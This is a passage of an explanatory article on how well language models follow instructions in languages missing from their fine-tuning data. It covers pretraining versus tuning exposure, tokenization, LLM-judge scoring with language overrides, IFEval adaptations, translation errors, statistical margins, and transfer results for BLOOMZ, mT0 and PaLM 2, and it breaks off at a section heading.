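# How well language models follow instructions in languages missing from their fine-tuning data

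## What counts as a seen or an unseen language

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. Developers teach it to follow requests by training it on example requests paired with good answers, the great majority of them in English. Someone who asks for help in Welsh or Wolof therefore depends on a skill the model learned mostly in other languages. When training in one language improves a model's performance in another, researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. To measure it, they compare scores in languages that the examples included with scores in languages that the examples left out. Sorting languages into these two groups is difficult because training happens in stages, and a language can be present in one stage and missing from the next.

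### How developers make a chat model

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. Repeating this over hundreds of billions of tokens, or trillions for recent models, produces a base model.

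BLOOM, an open model from 2022 with 176 billion parameters, is unusually well documented. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, list the contents of its pretraining corpus, ROOTS, which has 1.61 terabytes of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Like any base model, BLOOM continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, since web pages often have several in a row.

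Instruction tuning changes that by training the base model further on pairs of instructions and good responses, usually with the same next-token method. Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, turned BLOOM into BLOOMZ this way, adjusting the parameters only for errors in the response, not in the instruction. They tuned the largest BLOOMZ model on about 2 billion tokens, compared with roughly 350 billion in pretraining. With so little tuning, most of what a model can do with a language's words and grammar has to come from pretraining.

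Chat models of 2026 usually go through more than pretraining and instruction tuning. Preference training pushes a model towards the answers that human or automatic graders prefer, and in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks and gets a reward for success. Post-training means all training after pretraining, including instruction tuning. One base model can also be tuned into several different models. *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Üstün and colleagues, 2026) describes a small base model pretrained on text in 70 languages and four instruction-tuned versions of it, one for all regions and three for particular regions.

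### Why the examples are mostly in English

In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the examples in two of the largest open instruction-tuning sets. English made up 95% of the Tulu 3 set, which has 0.94 million examples, and 99% of SmolTalk, which has about 1.1 million. Companies keep most post-training data private, so outsiders cannot check whether it is more balanced.

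Part of the explanation is that developers like to build on requests that real people have typed into chatbots, and the public logs of these requests are mostly in English. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) took 600 conversations from one such log, LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found that 76.3% were in English, although English accounts for only about 26% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian each appeared once.

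The other part is cost, since writing examples by hand is expensive in any language and few organisations have paid for it outside English. The Aya dataset, the largest collection from native speakers at the time, took a year and 2,997 participants in 110 countries, according to *Aya Model* (2024). It has 204,000 pairs in 65 languages, less than a fifth of the size of SmolTalk. Of those pairs, 688 are in Chichewa, a major language of Malawi, and *BYOL* (2026) supplements them with translations from English, Italian, German, French and Spanish. The three usual ways to extend tuning data beyond English are translation, templates that turn existing datasets into requests and answers, and writing by hand, according to *Pragyaan* (2025), a project on Indian languages.

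Pretraining text also leans towards English. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates each model's pretraining mix by having it generate random text and counting the languages in the output, assuming that the output mirrors the training data. English made up a much larger share of that output than it does of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers commonly use. Even so, pretraining usually includes many languages that the tuning examples leave out, which is why the question of transfer is interesting.

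### Four cases of exposure

A language counts as seen here if it appears in the instruction-tuning data and unseen if it does not, whether or not it appeared in the pretraining text. Some papers instead use "unseen" for languages missing from pretraining, so comparing figures across papers requires checking which meaning each one uses.

Ji and Chen (2024), in *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, asked both questions about a 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM. Their tuning data, Bactrian-X, consists of English instructions and translations of them, with an equal share for each of 52 languages. The languages on which they tested the model fall into all four cases:

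| Language | In the pretraining text? | In the tuning data? |
|---|---|---|
| Quechua | no | no |
| Basque | yes | no |
| Haitian | yes, according to Ji and Chen | no |
| Estonian | no | yes |
| Russian | no | yes |
| Swahili | yes | yes |

Basque is the cleanest test of transfer. The base model's pretraining data included 2.4 gigabytes of Basque text, so the open question is whether instruction following learned from examples in other languages also works in Basque. Estonian poses a different problem because the tuning examples have to teach some of the language as well as how to follow instructions. Quechua is missing from both the pretraining text and the tuning examples. The seen-unseen gap, the difference in average score between seen and unseen languages on the same test, is easiest to interpret when it compares languages like Swahili with languages like Basque. If the unseen languages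 include Quechua, the gap also reflects the effect of missing pretraining text, which no choice of tuning languages could have avoided.

Whether a language is seen or unseen depends on the model. Ji and Chen trained 52 versions of their model, starting with English alone and adding one language each time. Estonian was the tenth language, so it is unseen for the first nine versions and seen for the other 43. Sutawika and colleagues tuned BLOOMZ on examples in the same 46 languages as ROOTS, so every language is in both pretraining and fine-tuning or in neither. They tuned a variant, BLOOMZ-P3, on English examples only, which made the other 45 languages pretraining-only. They also tuned mT5, a Google model with 101 pretraining languages, on the 46-language set, which left more than half of mT5's languages unseen.

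Haitian is a doubtful entry in the table. Ji and Chen count it among BLOOM's pretraining languages, but it is not on Le Scao and colleagues' list of 46. The corpus probably still contained some Haitian.

### Traces of languages that nobody meant to include

Sutawika and colleagues searched ROOTS for stray languages because BLOOMZ did better than chance on some tests in languages that its makers had never put into either stage of training. They drew a random 1% of the corpus, 51 million documents, and ran language identification software on each sentence. Then they compared the result with the language the document was filed under.

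The sample contained small amounts of many supposedly absent languages. Thai made up 0.006% of it, Russian 0.03%, Estonian 0.06%, Haitian 0.12%, Italian 0.28% and Japanese 0.54%, compared with 46% for English. Text in these languages was found inside other documents. About half of the Russian was in documents classified as English, and another 19% was in program code, where it may have come from programmers' comments.

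A small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. Sutawika and colleagues estimate that Thai, at 0.006% of ROOTS, has about 20 million tokens, the length of many dozens of novels. By the same arithmetic, Burmese, the rarest language they report at 0.00003%, would have about 100,000 tokens.

The official list is also a poor guide to which languages appear most in the corpus. Swahili is listed, with 236 megabytes, or about 0.015% of the corpus. Russian is not listed, but the Russian text that got in anyway makes up roughly twice that share. Twi, a language of Ghana, is listed with 1.3 megabytes, while Thai, which is unlisted, has a share about 75 times larger. The figures for listed languages count bytes and those for unlisted languages count sentences, so the comparison between Russian and Swahili is loose, but the gap between Thai and Twi is wide enough to allow for a large error.

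Some of the traces may also be labeling errors. A share of 0.006% is about one sentence in 17,000, and language identification software can easily make mistakes more often than that, especially on short or mixed-language sentences. Thai is fairly easy to identify because it has its own alphabet. Haitian is harder because it takes most of its vocabulary from French, which makes up 16% of the sample, so some of the sentences labeled Haitian may be French.

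Outsiders can seldom run this kind of search for recent models. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models*, tested six families of open models, and none of the developers had released their training data. Official lists of supported languages can leave out languages that were in the training data. Meta lists eight for Llama 3.1 but says the training text covered more. Larger training sets also make accidental exposure more likely. Alibaba's Qwen 3 was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens. If Thai made up the same tiny share of that text as it did of ROOTS, the text would have included about 2 billion tokens of Thai. For any language with a presence on the web, "absent from pretraining" is best read as "rare and not deliberately included".

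Fine-tuning data also contain stray examples in other languages. The 5% of Tulu 3 that is not English could be as many as 47,000 examples, more than enough to matter if a researcher describes a model tuned on it as English-only. Researchers studying unseen languages have to filter out such examples or start from a dataset whose languages are known.

### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has much digital text available for training and a low-resource language has little. Most authors draw the line by feel. Chen and Jumelet, who compared grammar scores before and after post-training, used token counts from Common Crawl to sort 101 languages into four tiers:

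| Tier | Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super High | more than 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian, Spanish |
| High | 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | Portuguese, Dutch, Turkish, Basque, Estonian |
| Mid | 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Gujarati, Welsh, Breton |
| Low/Zero | 10 million or less | 36 | Abkhazian, Wolof, Gothic |

The tiers are broad. Within High, the language with the most text can have a hundred times as much as the one with the least, and Low/Zero groups Wolof, which has millions of speakers, with the extinct languages Gothic and Hittite. The tiers cover only the 101 languages in one grammar test, so they leave out several large languages, including Chinese and Japanese, as well as Quechua and Haitian.

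The amount of text that exists in a language does not determine how much of it a given model was trained on. BLOOM's makers collected text in Wolof, which is in the bottom tier, but not in Russian, which is in the top tier. Their choice depended partly on volunteers, since three or more participants fluent in a language could add it if they took charge of selecting its sources. Chen and Jumelet treat the tiers as a stand-in for exposure that may fit some model families better than others.

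### Script, family and tokens

Languages also differ in how close they are to the ones in the tuning data. One kind of closeness is a shared script, or writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic or Bengali. German, Turkish and Vietnamese belong to three different families but all use Latin script, so their texts share many letters, names and loanwords.

A language family is a group of languages that descend from a common ancestor. English and Bengali are both Indo-European, though they have no letters in common. Basque uses the same alphabet as English but has no known living relatives.

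A language's script and family both affect how its text reaches the model, because a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) describes a common way to build that vocabulary, byte-pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Common words in well-represented languages become single tokens, while text in rare languages stays in fragments, sometimes as small as the individual bytes of a letter.

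Tokenizers split text into much smaller pieces in some languages than in others. The average Qwen2.5 (2024) token covers 4.7 characters in English but only 0.7 to 1.1 in four Indic languages, according to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026). Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, examined the tokenizers of ten popular models and found that a sentence in a low-resource language generally takes several times as many tokens as its English counterpart. Languages that share a script can also differ. Latvian and Portuguese both use Latin letters, but *To Each Language Its Tokenizer* (2026) reports that Llama 3 uses 2.1 times as many tokens for Latvian as a tokenizer built only for that language, and 1.3 times as many for Portuguese. The difference is smaller for Tiny Aya, which uses 1.45 times as many for Latvian and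 1.10 times as many for Portuguese.

Developers set the tokenizer before pretraining, and tuned versions of the model use the same one, so adding instruction examples in a language does not by itself change how the model splits that language's words. Fragmentation also distorts comparisons of data size. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, a million tokens of text in one of those four Indic languages contain less than a quarter as many characters as a million tokens of English.

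## How answers are scored in different languages

Measuring the gap between seen and unseen languages requires scores that are comparable across languages. Arithmetic and multiple-choice questions have an answer key, so a program can mark them in any language. Most requests to a chat assistant have no key, since there are many good ways to plan a wedding or explain Fermat's last theorem. Paying fluent speakers to read thousands of answers in a dozen languages is expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Others test only requests that a program can check.

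### Comparing two answers

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), Shaham, Herzig and colleagues studied how well models follow instructions in languages missing from their tuning examples. They tuned copies of PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on various mixes of languages and used PaLM 2-L, a larger model from the same family, as the judge. Each language had 617 test prompts. For each prompt, the judge received the prompt and two models' answers, then output the number of the better answer.

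LLM judges are sensitive to the order in which they receive the answers, so Shaham and colleagues ran every comparison twice, with the order swapped. An answer that the judge picked both times won and counted 1. If the pick changed with the order, the comparison was a tie and counted 0.5. A loss counted 0. The score is the average, as a percentage:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{number of prompts}}$$

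A model with 200 wins, 150 ties and 267 losses would get 44.6.

The opponent depends on the language of the test. For a language L, it is the same base model tuned only on examples in L. If D is the tuning data under test and D_L is the full training set in language L, the instruction-following score is

$$IF_L(M_D) = S{\times}S(M_{D_L}, M_D)$$

S×S stands for the side-by-side comparison, and M_D is the model being scored. A score of 50 means the two models perform equally well in L, and 0 means M_D loses on every prompt. A score of 45 in an unseen language therefore means that M_D does almost as well as if all its tuning examples had been in that language.

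This measures transfer well but not quality, because the opponent is different in each language. If the base model is weak in Hindi, the Hindi-tuned opponent will be weak too, and a model tuned on English could score 50 even though both write bad Hindi. Shaham and colleagues checked for this in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew by asking two native speakers to rate 50 of the opponent's answers as excellent, pass or fail. The ratings were at least as good as those published for a well-regarded English model. They did not run this check in Swahili, Estonian or Hindi, where a weak opponent seems more likely.

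### Grading one answer and checking its language

*Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2024) compares tuning in one language with tuning in several. GPT-3.5 graded each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 3. The test used 50 prompts in eight languages, six that were in the fine-tuning data and two (Bengali and Norwegian) that were not.

Their instructions told the judge that an answer must be in the language of the request, but GPT-3.5 did not always apply the rule. In one case the prompt asked in Chinese for help with planning a wedding, the model replied in English, and GPT-3.5 gave the reply a 3. Chen, Ji and colleagues therefore ran language identification software on every answer and let its result override the judge:

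$$\text{score} = \text{grade} \times \text{language match}$$

An answer gets 1 point for language match if it is in the language of the request and 0 if it is not. The total score over 50 prompts can range from 0 to 150, and a model that always answers in the right language gets at least 50.

In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) used a milder override in their experiments on the amount of tuning data and model size. GPT-4o graded answers to 200 prompts per language from 1 to 5, and any answer in the wrong language got a 1. They reasoned that models with weak multilingual skills tend to answer in English, and that a judge may still grade those answers highly.

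The choice of override can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A gets a 3 on 40 prompts and a 1 on the other 10, while model B gets a 3 on 5 prompts and a 2 on the rest. B always answers in the right language, but A sometimes answers in English, and the judge gives those answers a 3.

| | Judge's grades alone | Wrong language counts as 1 | Wrong language counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
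| Model A, 10 answers in English | 130 | 110 | 100 |
| Model A, 20 answers in English | 130 | 90 | 70 |
| Model B, no answers in English | 105 | 105 | 105 |

A is well ahead of B on the judge's grades alone. If 20 of A's answers are in English, B comes out ahead whether wrong-language answers are scored 1 or 0. If ten are in English, A still wins when those answers are scored 1 but loses when they are scored 0.

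Neither rule fits every case. Shaham and colleagues point out that an English reply to a French prompt can still be very helpful, and that a request for a translation or for code may call for another language. They used no override because a manual check of 240 answers found 239 in the language of the prompt. Language identification software can also confuse written Norwegian and Danish because they are so similar, and under the multiplication rule each such mistake gives a good Norwegian answer a score of zero. Norwegian was one of only two unseen languages in the test by Chen, Ji and colleagues, so these errors would have made the gap look larger.

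An override also combines two different failures into one number, so a model that answers Bengali speakers in excellent English can get the same total as one that answers in poor Bengali. Reporting language agreement (the share of answers in the language of the request) alongside the judge's raw grade separates the two failures. Chen, Ji and colleagues do something similar by also comparing totals before and after the override.

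### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a test made of instructions that can be checked without judgement, such as how many bullet points to write. It has 541 English prompts, each with one or more constraints drawn from 25 types, such as a minimum number of words, a keyword that must appear three times, a ban on commas, or an answer entirely in the data format JSON. A short program for each type decides whether the answer complies.

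IFEval gives two scores. The instruction-level score is the share of constraints that the model met, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which it met all of them. An answer that meets two of its three constraints gets credit for those two in the instruction-level score but counts as a failure in the prompt-level score. In late 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% at the instruction level and 76.9% at the prompt level.

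Both scores also have strict and loose versions. A strict check can fail a good answer on a technicality, such as asterisks for bold type inside a required closing phrase. The loose check also tests seven altered copies of the answer, made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these. The answer passes if the original or any copy passes. This lets some bad answers through, because removing the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

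Many of the constraints depend on English writing conventions. Hindi, Arabic and Chinese have no capital letters, so any text in them satisfies a ban on capitals and none can satisfy a request to write only in capitals. IFEval's own prompts of this type require an English answer, so their translations test whether a model can write in English when the request is in another language. Chinese, Japanese and Thai do not put spaces between words. A program that splits text at spaces would count a whole Chinese sentence as one word, so a long essay would fail "at least 400 words" and pass "at most 50 words". A program that looks only for the English comma will miss Chinese and Arabic commas, which are different characters. Hindi sentences usually end with a vertical bar, so a program that counts sentences by their full stops will miscount them.

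Keyword checks can fail even in languages with Latin script, because a correct sentence may need an inflected form that the program does not recognise. Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026), whose *IndicIFEval* adapts the test to 14 Indian languages, add that the word order of these languages often makes it unnatural or ungrammatical to start an answer with a given word. They dropped 51 of the 541 prompts, translated keywords separately before putting them into the prompts, and replaced the tool for splitting text into words and sentences with one made for Indian scripts. Native speakers then checked the prompts.

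Without such repairs, the errors can raise or lower scores, but they seem to lower them overall. Jayakumar and colleagues cite a 30-language test from 2025, Marco-Bench-MIF, in which machine-translated prompts understated accuracy by 7 to 22% compared with prompts adapted to each language. The repairs must be redone for each writing system, which helps explain why most tests of this kind still centre on English, as *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) reports. One exception, M-IFEval, has separate rules for French, Japanese and Spanish, including a ban on katakana, one of the Japanese scripts.

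Even a well-adapted test of this kind measures only the form of an answer. An answer can have exactly three bullet points and still be wrong, or be in English when the prompt was in Basque. Unless the program also checks the language, a model that answers in English could satisfy many of the constraints, and the gap between languages seen and unseen in fine-tuning would look smaller than it is.

### How far judges agree with people

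Shaham and colleagues tested their judge by comparing its choices of the better answer with those of two native speakers, using 50 prompts in each of four languages. They scored agreement as 1 if the judge and the person made the same choice, 0.5 if only one of them called a tie, and 0 if they chose opposite answers.

| Language | Judge and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|
| English | 79.5% | 85% |
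| Spanish | 77% | 80% |
| Russian | 76.5% | 79% |
| Hebrew | 75% | 82% |

The judge agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. The gap was largest in Hebrew, at 7 points, but with about a hundred comparisons per language, a difference of a few points could easily be due to chance.

Chen, Ji and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and human graders put models in the same order by total score. They had people grade the answers of 12 models and correlated the 12 human totals with GPT-3.5's totals. The averages in the table below are calculated from their published totals.

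| Language | Correlation | Judge's average total | Human average total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.92 | 117.5 | 112.8 | 5 |
| Spanish | 0.97 | 114.3 | 106.5 | 8 |
| Chinese | 0.87 | 96.9 | 89.5 | 7 |
| Bulgarian | 0.92 | 89.8 | 76.7 | 13 |

Correlations between 0.87 and 0.97 are high, but they were easier to reach because some of the 12 models were plainly better than others. The models came from several families and ranged from 1.1 to 7.1 billion parameters. Models of similar quality are harder to rank. Two of the models were versions of BLOOM with 7.1 billion parameters, one tuned in several languages and one only in the language of the test. In English, the judge scored the single-language version higher, 122 to 113, while the human graders scored the multilingual version higher, 119.5 to 111.5.

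Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge scores everything in one language too high, which matters when measuring gaps between languages. GPT-3.5 put the average Bulgarian total 28 points below the English one, while human graders put it 36 points below, so the judge underestimated the gap by almost a quarter. Part of the difference may come from the scales, because people could give an unreadable answer a 0, while the judge's lowest grade was 1.

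All of these languages have plenty of text online. For languages with less, the evidence is worse. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five judges the same material in different languages, 25 in all, across five tasks. Every answer they submitted was a reference answer from the dataset, so an ideal judge would have marked all of them correct in every language. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often verdicts agree with how often they would agree by chance:

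$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P is the observed rate of agreement between pairs of languages, and P_e is the rate expected by chance. The score is 1 for perfect consistency and 0 for chance agreement. The average was about 0.3, and low-resource languages did especially badly. Neither a larger judge nor one trained on multilingual data was reliably more consistent.

A kappa of 0.3 can occur even when verdicts mostly agree, because kappa drops sharply when nearly all verdicts are the same. GPT-3.5 marked 97.7% of the answers in one reading test as correct and had a kappa of only 0.14, which works out to matching verdicts in about 96% of comparisons between two languages. GPT-4o's results on school mathematics are more worrying. It accepted 85% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.24, which works out to different verdicts on the same answer in about one in five comparisons.

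A judge can be consistent without being accurate. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) measured consistency and accuracy on six datasets. Its baseline judge was most consistent on a hard knowledge test, with a kappa of 0.55, but gave the right verdict only 56% of the time. On a test of choosing a story's ending, it was right 74% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.24.

The judges that Fu and Liu tested date from 2024 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 may well do better, but researchers don't always check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveyed 33 papers that used LLM judges on several languages or on low-resource ones. Twenty-three compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, though that language was sometimes English. Eight made no such comparison. Three of those eight judged low-resource languages, and one of the three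 used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text. None of the 33 papers covered an Indigenous American or Pacific language.

The survey cites work from 2024 in which model judges agreed less with people on Bengali and Odia. Another 2024 experiment, on nine languages, found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when human raters disagreed with each other, most of all in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. Unseen languages often fall into these groups, and a judge that overrates answers in them will make the gap between seen and unseen languages look smaller than it is, as GPT-3.5 did with the gap between English and Bulgarian.

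### What translated prompts hide

Researchers want the same prompts in every language so that they can compare languages fairly, and the cheapest way to get them is to translate an English set. Shaham and colleagues did this with Google Translate. A translated set includes the questions Hindi speakers ask only when English speakers ask them too, and translation adds mistakes.

In *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) tuned eight base models in Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They trained one version of each model on examples written by native speakers and others on the same number of examples translated from English. If native examples are better, the versions trained on them should score higher on a good test.

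Some tests did and others did not. These are the results for one model, Qwen1.5 with 7 billion parameters, with the two figures for translated examples coming from two translation systems:

| Test | Origin of the questions | Native examples | Translated examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMLU, exam questions | written in Chinese | 72.3 | 68.4 and 67.6 |
| MT-MMLU, exam questions | machine-translated from English | 50.2 | 49.6 and 49.8 |
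| XQuAD, extracting answers from a text | human-translated from English | 34.9 | 24.9 and 22.0 |

The translated exam alone would have shown no difference from using native examples. XQuAD is also a translation, but it did show a difference, perhaps because the model has to write its answer instead of picking an option.

Chen, Yu and colleagues then asked whether translated examples work less well because of translation mistakes or because they lack local knowledge. They translated the native Chinese examples into English and back, which adds mistakes but keeps the Chinese subject matter. In all ten comparisons, models tuned on these examples did better on CMMLU than models tuned on examples first written in English. The Russian results were mixed. The Chinese result suggests that local knowledge matters more than clean translation. It also means that a test made of translated English questions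 misses much of what makes a model serve Chinese speakers well. Since most tuning examples are in English, such a test probably overstates how well tuning transfers to other languages.

On open-ended questions, the results depended on the judge and on whether the questions were translated. On translated questions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the same Qwen model scored 187.5 with native examples, against 137.2 and 132.7 with the two alternatives, on a scale from 50 to 250. With Command R+ as the judge, the advantage of native examples was slight and appeared only in the larger models. On questions that users had originally written in the three languages, where native examples should have helped most, they gave no advantage with either judge.

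Translation mistakes can also distort scores. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, examined machine translations of English tests into 20 European languages. In a French version of a question about morality, "wrong" became "faux", which means "false". In a Slovenian maths problem, feet became metres, so the calculation no longer worked.

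Several models marked the errors in 651 translated items, and eight other models answered the items. A regression controlled for the language, the dataset, the model, flaws in the English original and whether the model had solved the English version. Accuracy was 6 to 8 percentage points lower when the translation contained an error, or 6 to 11 points lower if the model had solved the item in English. According to GPT-5.2, the most reliable annotator, 63% of the observations involved a faulty translation. A faulty translation lowered accuracy by 6.8 points on average, so errors lowered it by about 4.3 points overall.

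The estimate is a correlation based on error marks that agreed only moderately with those of professional translators. Chen, Yu and colleagues also found almost identical scores on machine-translated and professionally translated versions of the same exam in Spanish and Chinese. The damage probably varies with translation quality.

Thellmann and colleagues report that the translation errors hardly affected the order of the models, since they hurt all of them about equally. This helps anyone choosing between two models in one language, but not anyone comparing languages. If translation software makes more mistakes in Estonian than in Spanish, the Estonian score will be lower even if the model is equally good in both. When the software translates unseen languages worse than seen ones, the measured gap between them widens. A lenient judge narrows that gap, but there is no reason to expect the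 two errors to cancel out.

### How much a 50-prompt test can show

A set of prompts is a sample of what people might ask, so a different set would give a different score. If grades have a standard deviation of s across prompts, the 95% margin of error over n prompts is about 1.96 × s × √n for the total and 1.96 × s / √n for the average.

The table applies this to the tests above. The values of s are assumptions for illustration, not measurements.

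| Test | Prompts per language | Assumed s | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Ji and colleagues, total from 0 to 150 | 50 | 0.8 | ±11 |
| Shimabucoro and colleagues, average from 1 to 5 | 200 | 1.0 | ±0.14 |
| Shaham and colleagues, score from 0 to 100 | 617 | 0.45 | ±3.6 |
| Zhou and colleagues, prompt-level accuracy in % | 541 | 0.5 | ±4.2 |

With 50 prompts, a model with a true level of 110 could easily score 100 or 120. The override widens the margin for models that switch languages. If half of a model's answers get a 3 and half get a 0 for being in English, s is 1.5 and the margin grows to ±21. Comparing two models on the same prompts removes some of the noise, because a hard prompt lowers both scores. If the two models' grades have a correlation of 0.5, the margin for the difference between them is again about ±11. The judge and the human graders put two BLOOM models in opposite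 orders, but the gaps were only 9 and 8 points, so neither order is strong evidence that one model is better.

These margins don't include noise from tuning, which produces a slightly different model each time the same recipe is run. Three experiments by Shimabucoro and colleagues give a rough idea of the size of this noise. They use the same 7-billion-parameter base model and start from what appears to be an identical recipe, 10,000 English examples and nothing else. The average grades in English were 4.19, 4.20 and 4.25. In Korean, an unseen language, they were 3.44, 3.69 and 3.52, a spread of 0.25. A difference of that size between two training recipes could therefore be noise, even with 200 prompts.

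Adding more prompts does not make up for testing too few languages. Chen, Ji and colleagues tested two unseen languages, and Shimabucoro and colleagues tested three (Arabic, Korean and Portuguese). Suppose a model's true scores differ between languages with a standard deviation of 15 points on the 150-point scale, for reasons unrelated to tuning, such as the amount of pretraining text. The gap between the average of six seen languages and the average of two unseen ones would then have a margin of error of about ±24 points, even with unlimited prompts. Comparing scores in the same language between a model tuned on it and a model that was not avoids most of this error.

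## What carries over when a model is tuned in one language

The simplest way to test transfer is to tune a model in one language and try it in others. Muennighoff and colleagues, who made BLOOMZ, ran an early test of this kind in *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning* (2022). Their English-only tuning set, P3, rewrites existing datasets for tasks such as summarisation and question answering as requests with answers. Their multilingual set, xP3, adds 30 datasets and covers 46 languages, with English making up 39% of the data. The instructions in xP3 are still in English, so a typical Spanish example is Spanish text inside an English instruction.

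### Picking the right option

Muennighoff and colleagues tested the models on three kinds of task held out of both sets. In natural language inference, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In sentence completion, it picks the more sensible continuation, and in coreference resolution, it identifies what a pronoun refers to. The option to which the model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer, and the model doesn't write one itself. Random guessing would be right about 33% of the time on inference and 50% on the other two tasks.

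Before tuning, BLOOM scored close to chance on multilingual sentence completion. Tuning on P3 raised its average by more than half, although all the tuning examples were in English. Tuning on xP3, which includes other languages, helped more, but the added languages may not be the reason. xP3 also has more tasks and more varied instructions, and models tuned on it did better even in English.

Their results for mT0, the tuned version of mT5, allow a cleaner comparison. The unseen languages in the test were in mT0's pretraining text, while for BLOOMZ they are missing from both stages, apart from stray text. These are the accuracies with English instructions, for the 13-billion-parameter mT0 and the largest BLOOMZ:

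| Test | Chance | mT0, seen | mT0, unseen | BLOOMZ, seen | BLOOMZ, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, inference | 33 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 53.0 | 45.7 |
| XCOPA, sentence completion | 50 | 81.4 | 72.7 | 72.5 | 54.3 |
| XStoryCloze, story endings | 50 | 82.0 | 79.3 | 81.7 | 61.6 |
| XWinograd, pronouns | 50 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 60.1 | 56.0 |

mT0 does about as well in unseen languages as in seen ones on two of the tests and trails by 3 and 9 points on the others. The two groups contain different languages, so the small differences mean little. BLOOMZ loses between 4 and 20 points, which suggests that a lack of pretraining text costs a model much more than a lack of tuning examples.

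### Languages that nobody meant to include

Muennighoff and colleagues were surprised that BLOOMZ did better than chance in languages such as Thai, which made up only traces of its pretraining corpus. They conjecture that the models learn skills that don't depend on any one task or language.

They also raise the possibility that a model can partly solve the inference test without understanding the language, because a sentence that follows from another may look more like it. To check, they counted how many character changes it would take to turn the first sentence into the second. In Thai, the average was 79.1 when the second sentence followed, 81.5 when it contradicted the first and 82.6 when it did neither. They concluded that differences this small probably cannot explain the scores.

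That rules out one shortcut but not others. A model with very little Thai could still use a number that appears in both sentences, or a common word for "not", as a clue. The other tests give the conjecture mixed support. BLOOMZ scored 12 points above chance on story endings in unseen languages, which is hard to explain by surface clues, but only 4 points above chance on XCOPA.

The language of the instruction also mattered a great deal. When Muennighoff and colleagues machine-translated the inference instructions into the language of the test, BLOOMZ fell to 36.5% in unseen languages and 37.6% in seen ones, both close to guessing. On this task, then, BLOOMZ had mostly learned to apply an English instruction to foreign text, which is of limited use to someone who writes the whole request in Thai. Translating the instructions had much less effect on the other three tests, where scores in unseen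 languages dropped by 3 points or less.

Picking an option is also easier than writing an answer. Most xP3 examples have very short answers, and the tuned models' scores on translation and summarisation first rose and then fell during tuning. In one published example, BLOOMZ handled a request in another language correctly but answered in English.

### Tuning on each of twelve languages in turn

Shaham and colleagues tested open-ended requests of the kind people type into chatbots. They took 1,000 English examples from LIMA, a small hand-picked set, and 3,640 from OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced one. They used Google Translate to translate these into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. They tuned 12 copies of PaLM 2-S, each on all 4,640 examples in one language, and tested every copy in the other 11. All 12 languages are among the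 50 most common in PaLM 2's pretraining text, so the experiment isolates the effect of the tuning language fairly well.

Every copy followed instructions better than the untuned base model across the test languages. The copy tuned in English had the best average score, and those tuned in Italian and Spanish also did consistently well. The copy tuned in Hindi had the worst average, but it scored above 30 in 9 of the 11 other languages, on a scale where 50 means doing as well as a copy tuned in the test language.

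The ranking of tuning languages may partly reflect translation quality. Only the English examples were originals, and the others were translated by Google Translate, with its mistakes left in. If it makes more mistakes in Hindi than in Italian, the Hindi-tuned copy learned from worse examples, and its low scores are weaker evidence that tuning in Hindi carries over poorly to other languages.

The tuned copies almost always answered in the language of the request. Shaham and colleagues suggest that PaLM 2's multilingual pretraining explains this, since the more English-centred Llama models had often replied in the wrong language in earlier experiments.

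### What English-tuned models get wrong

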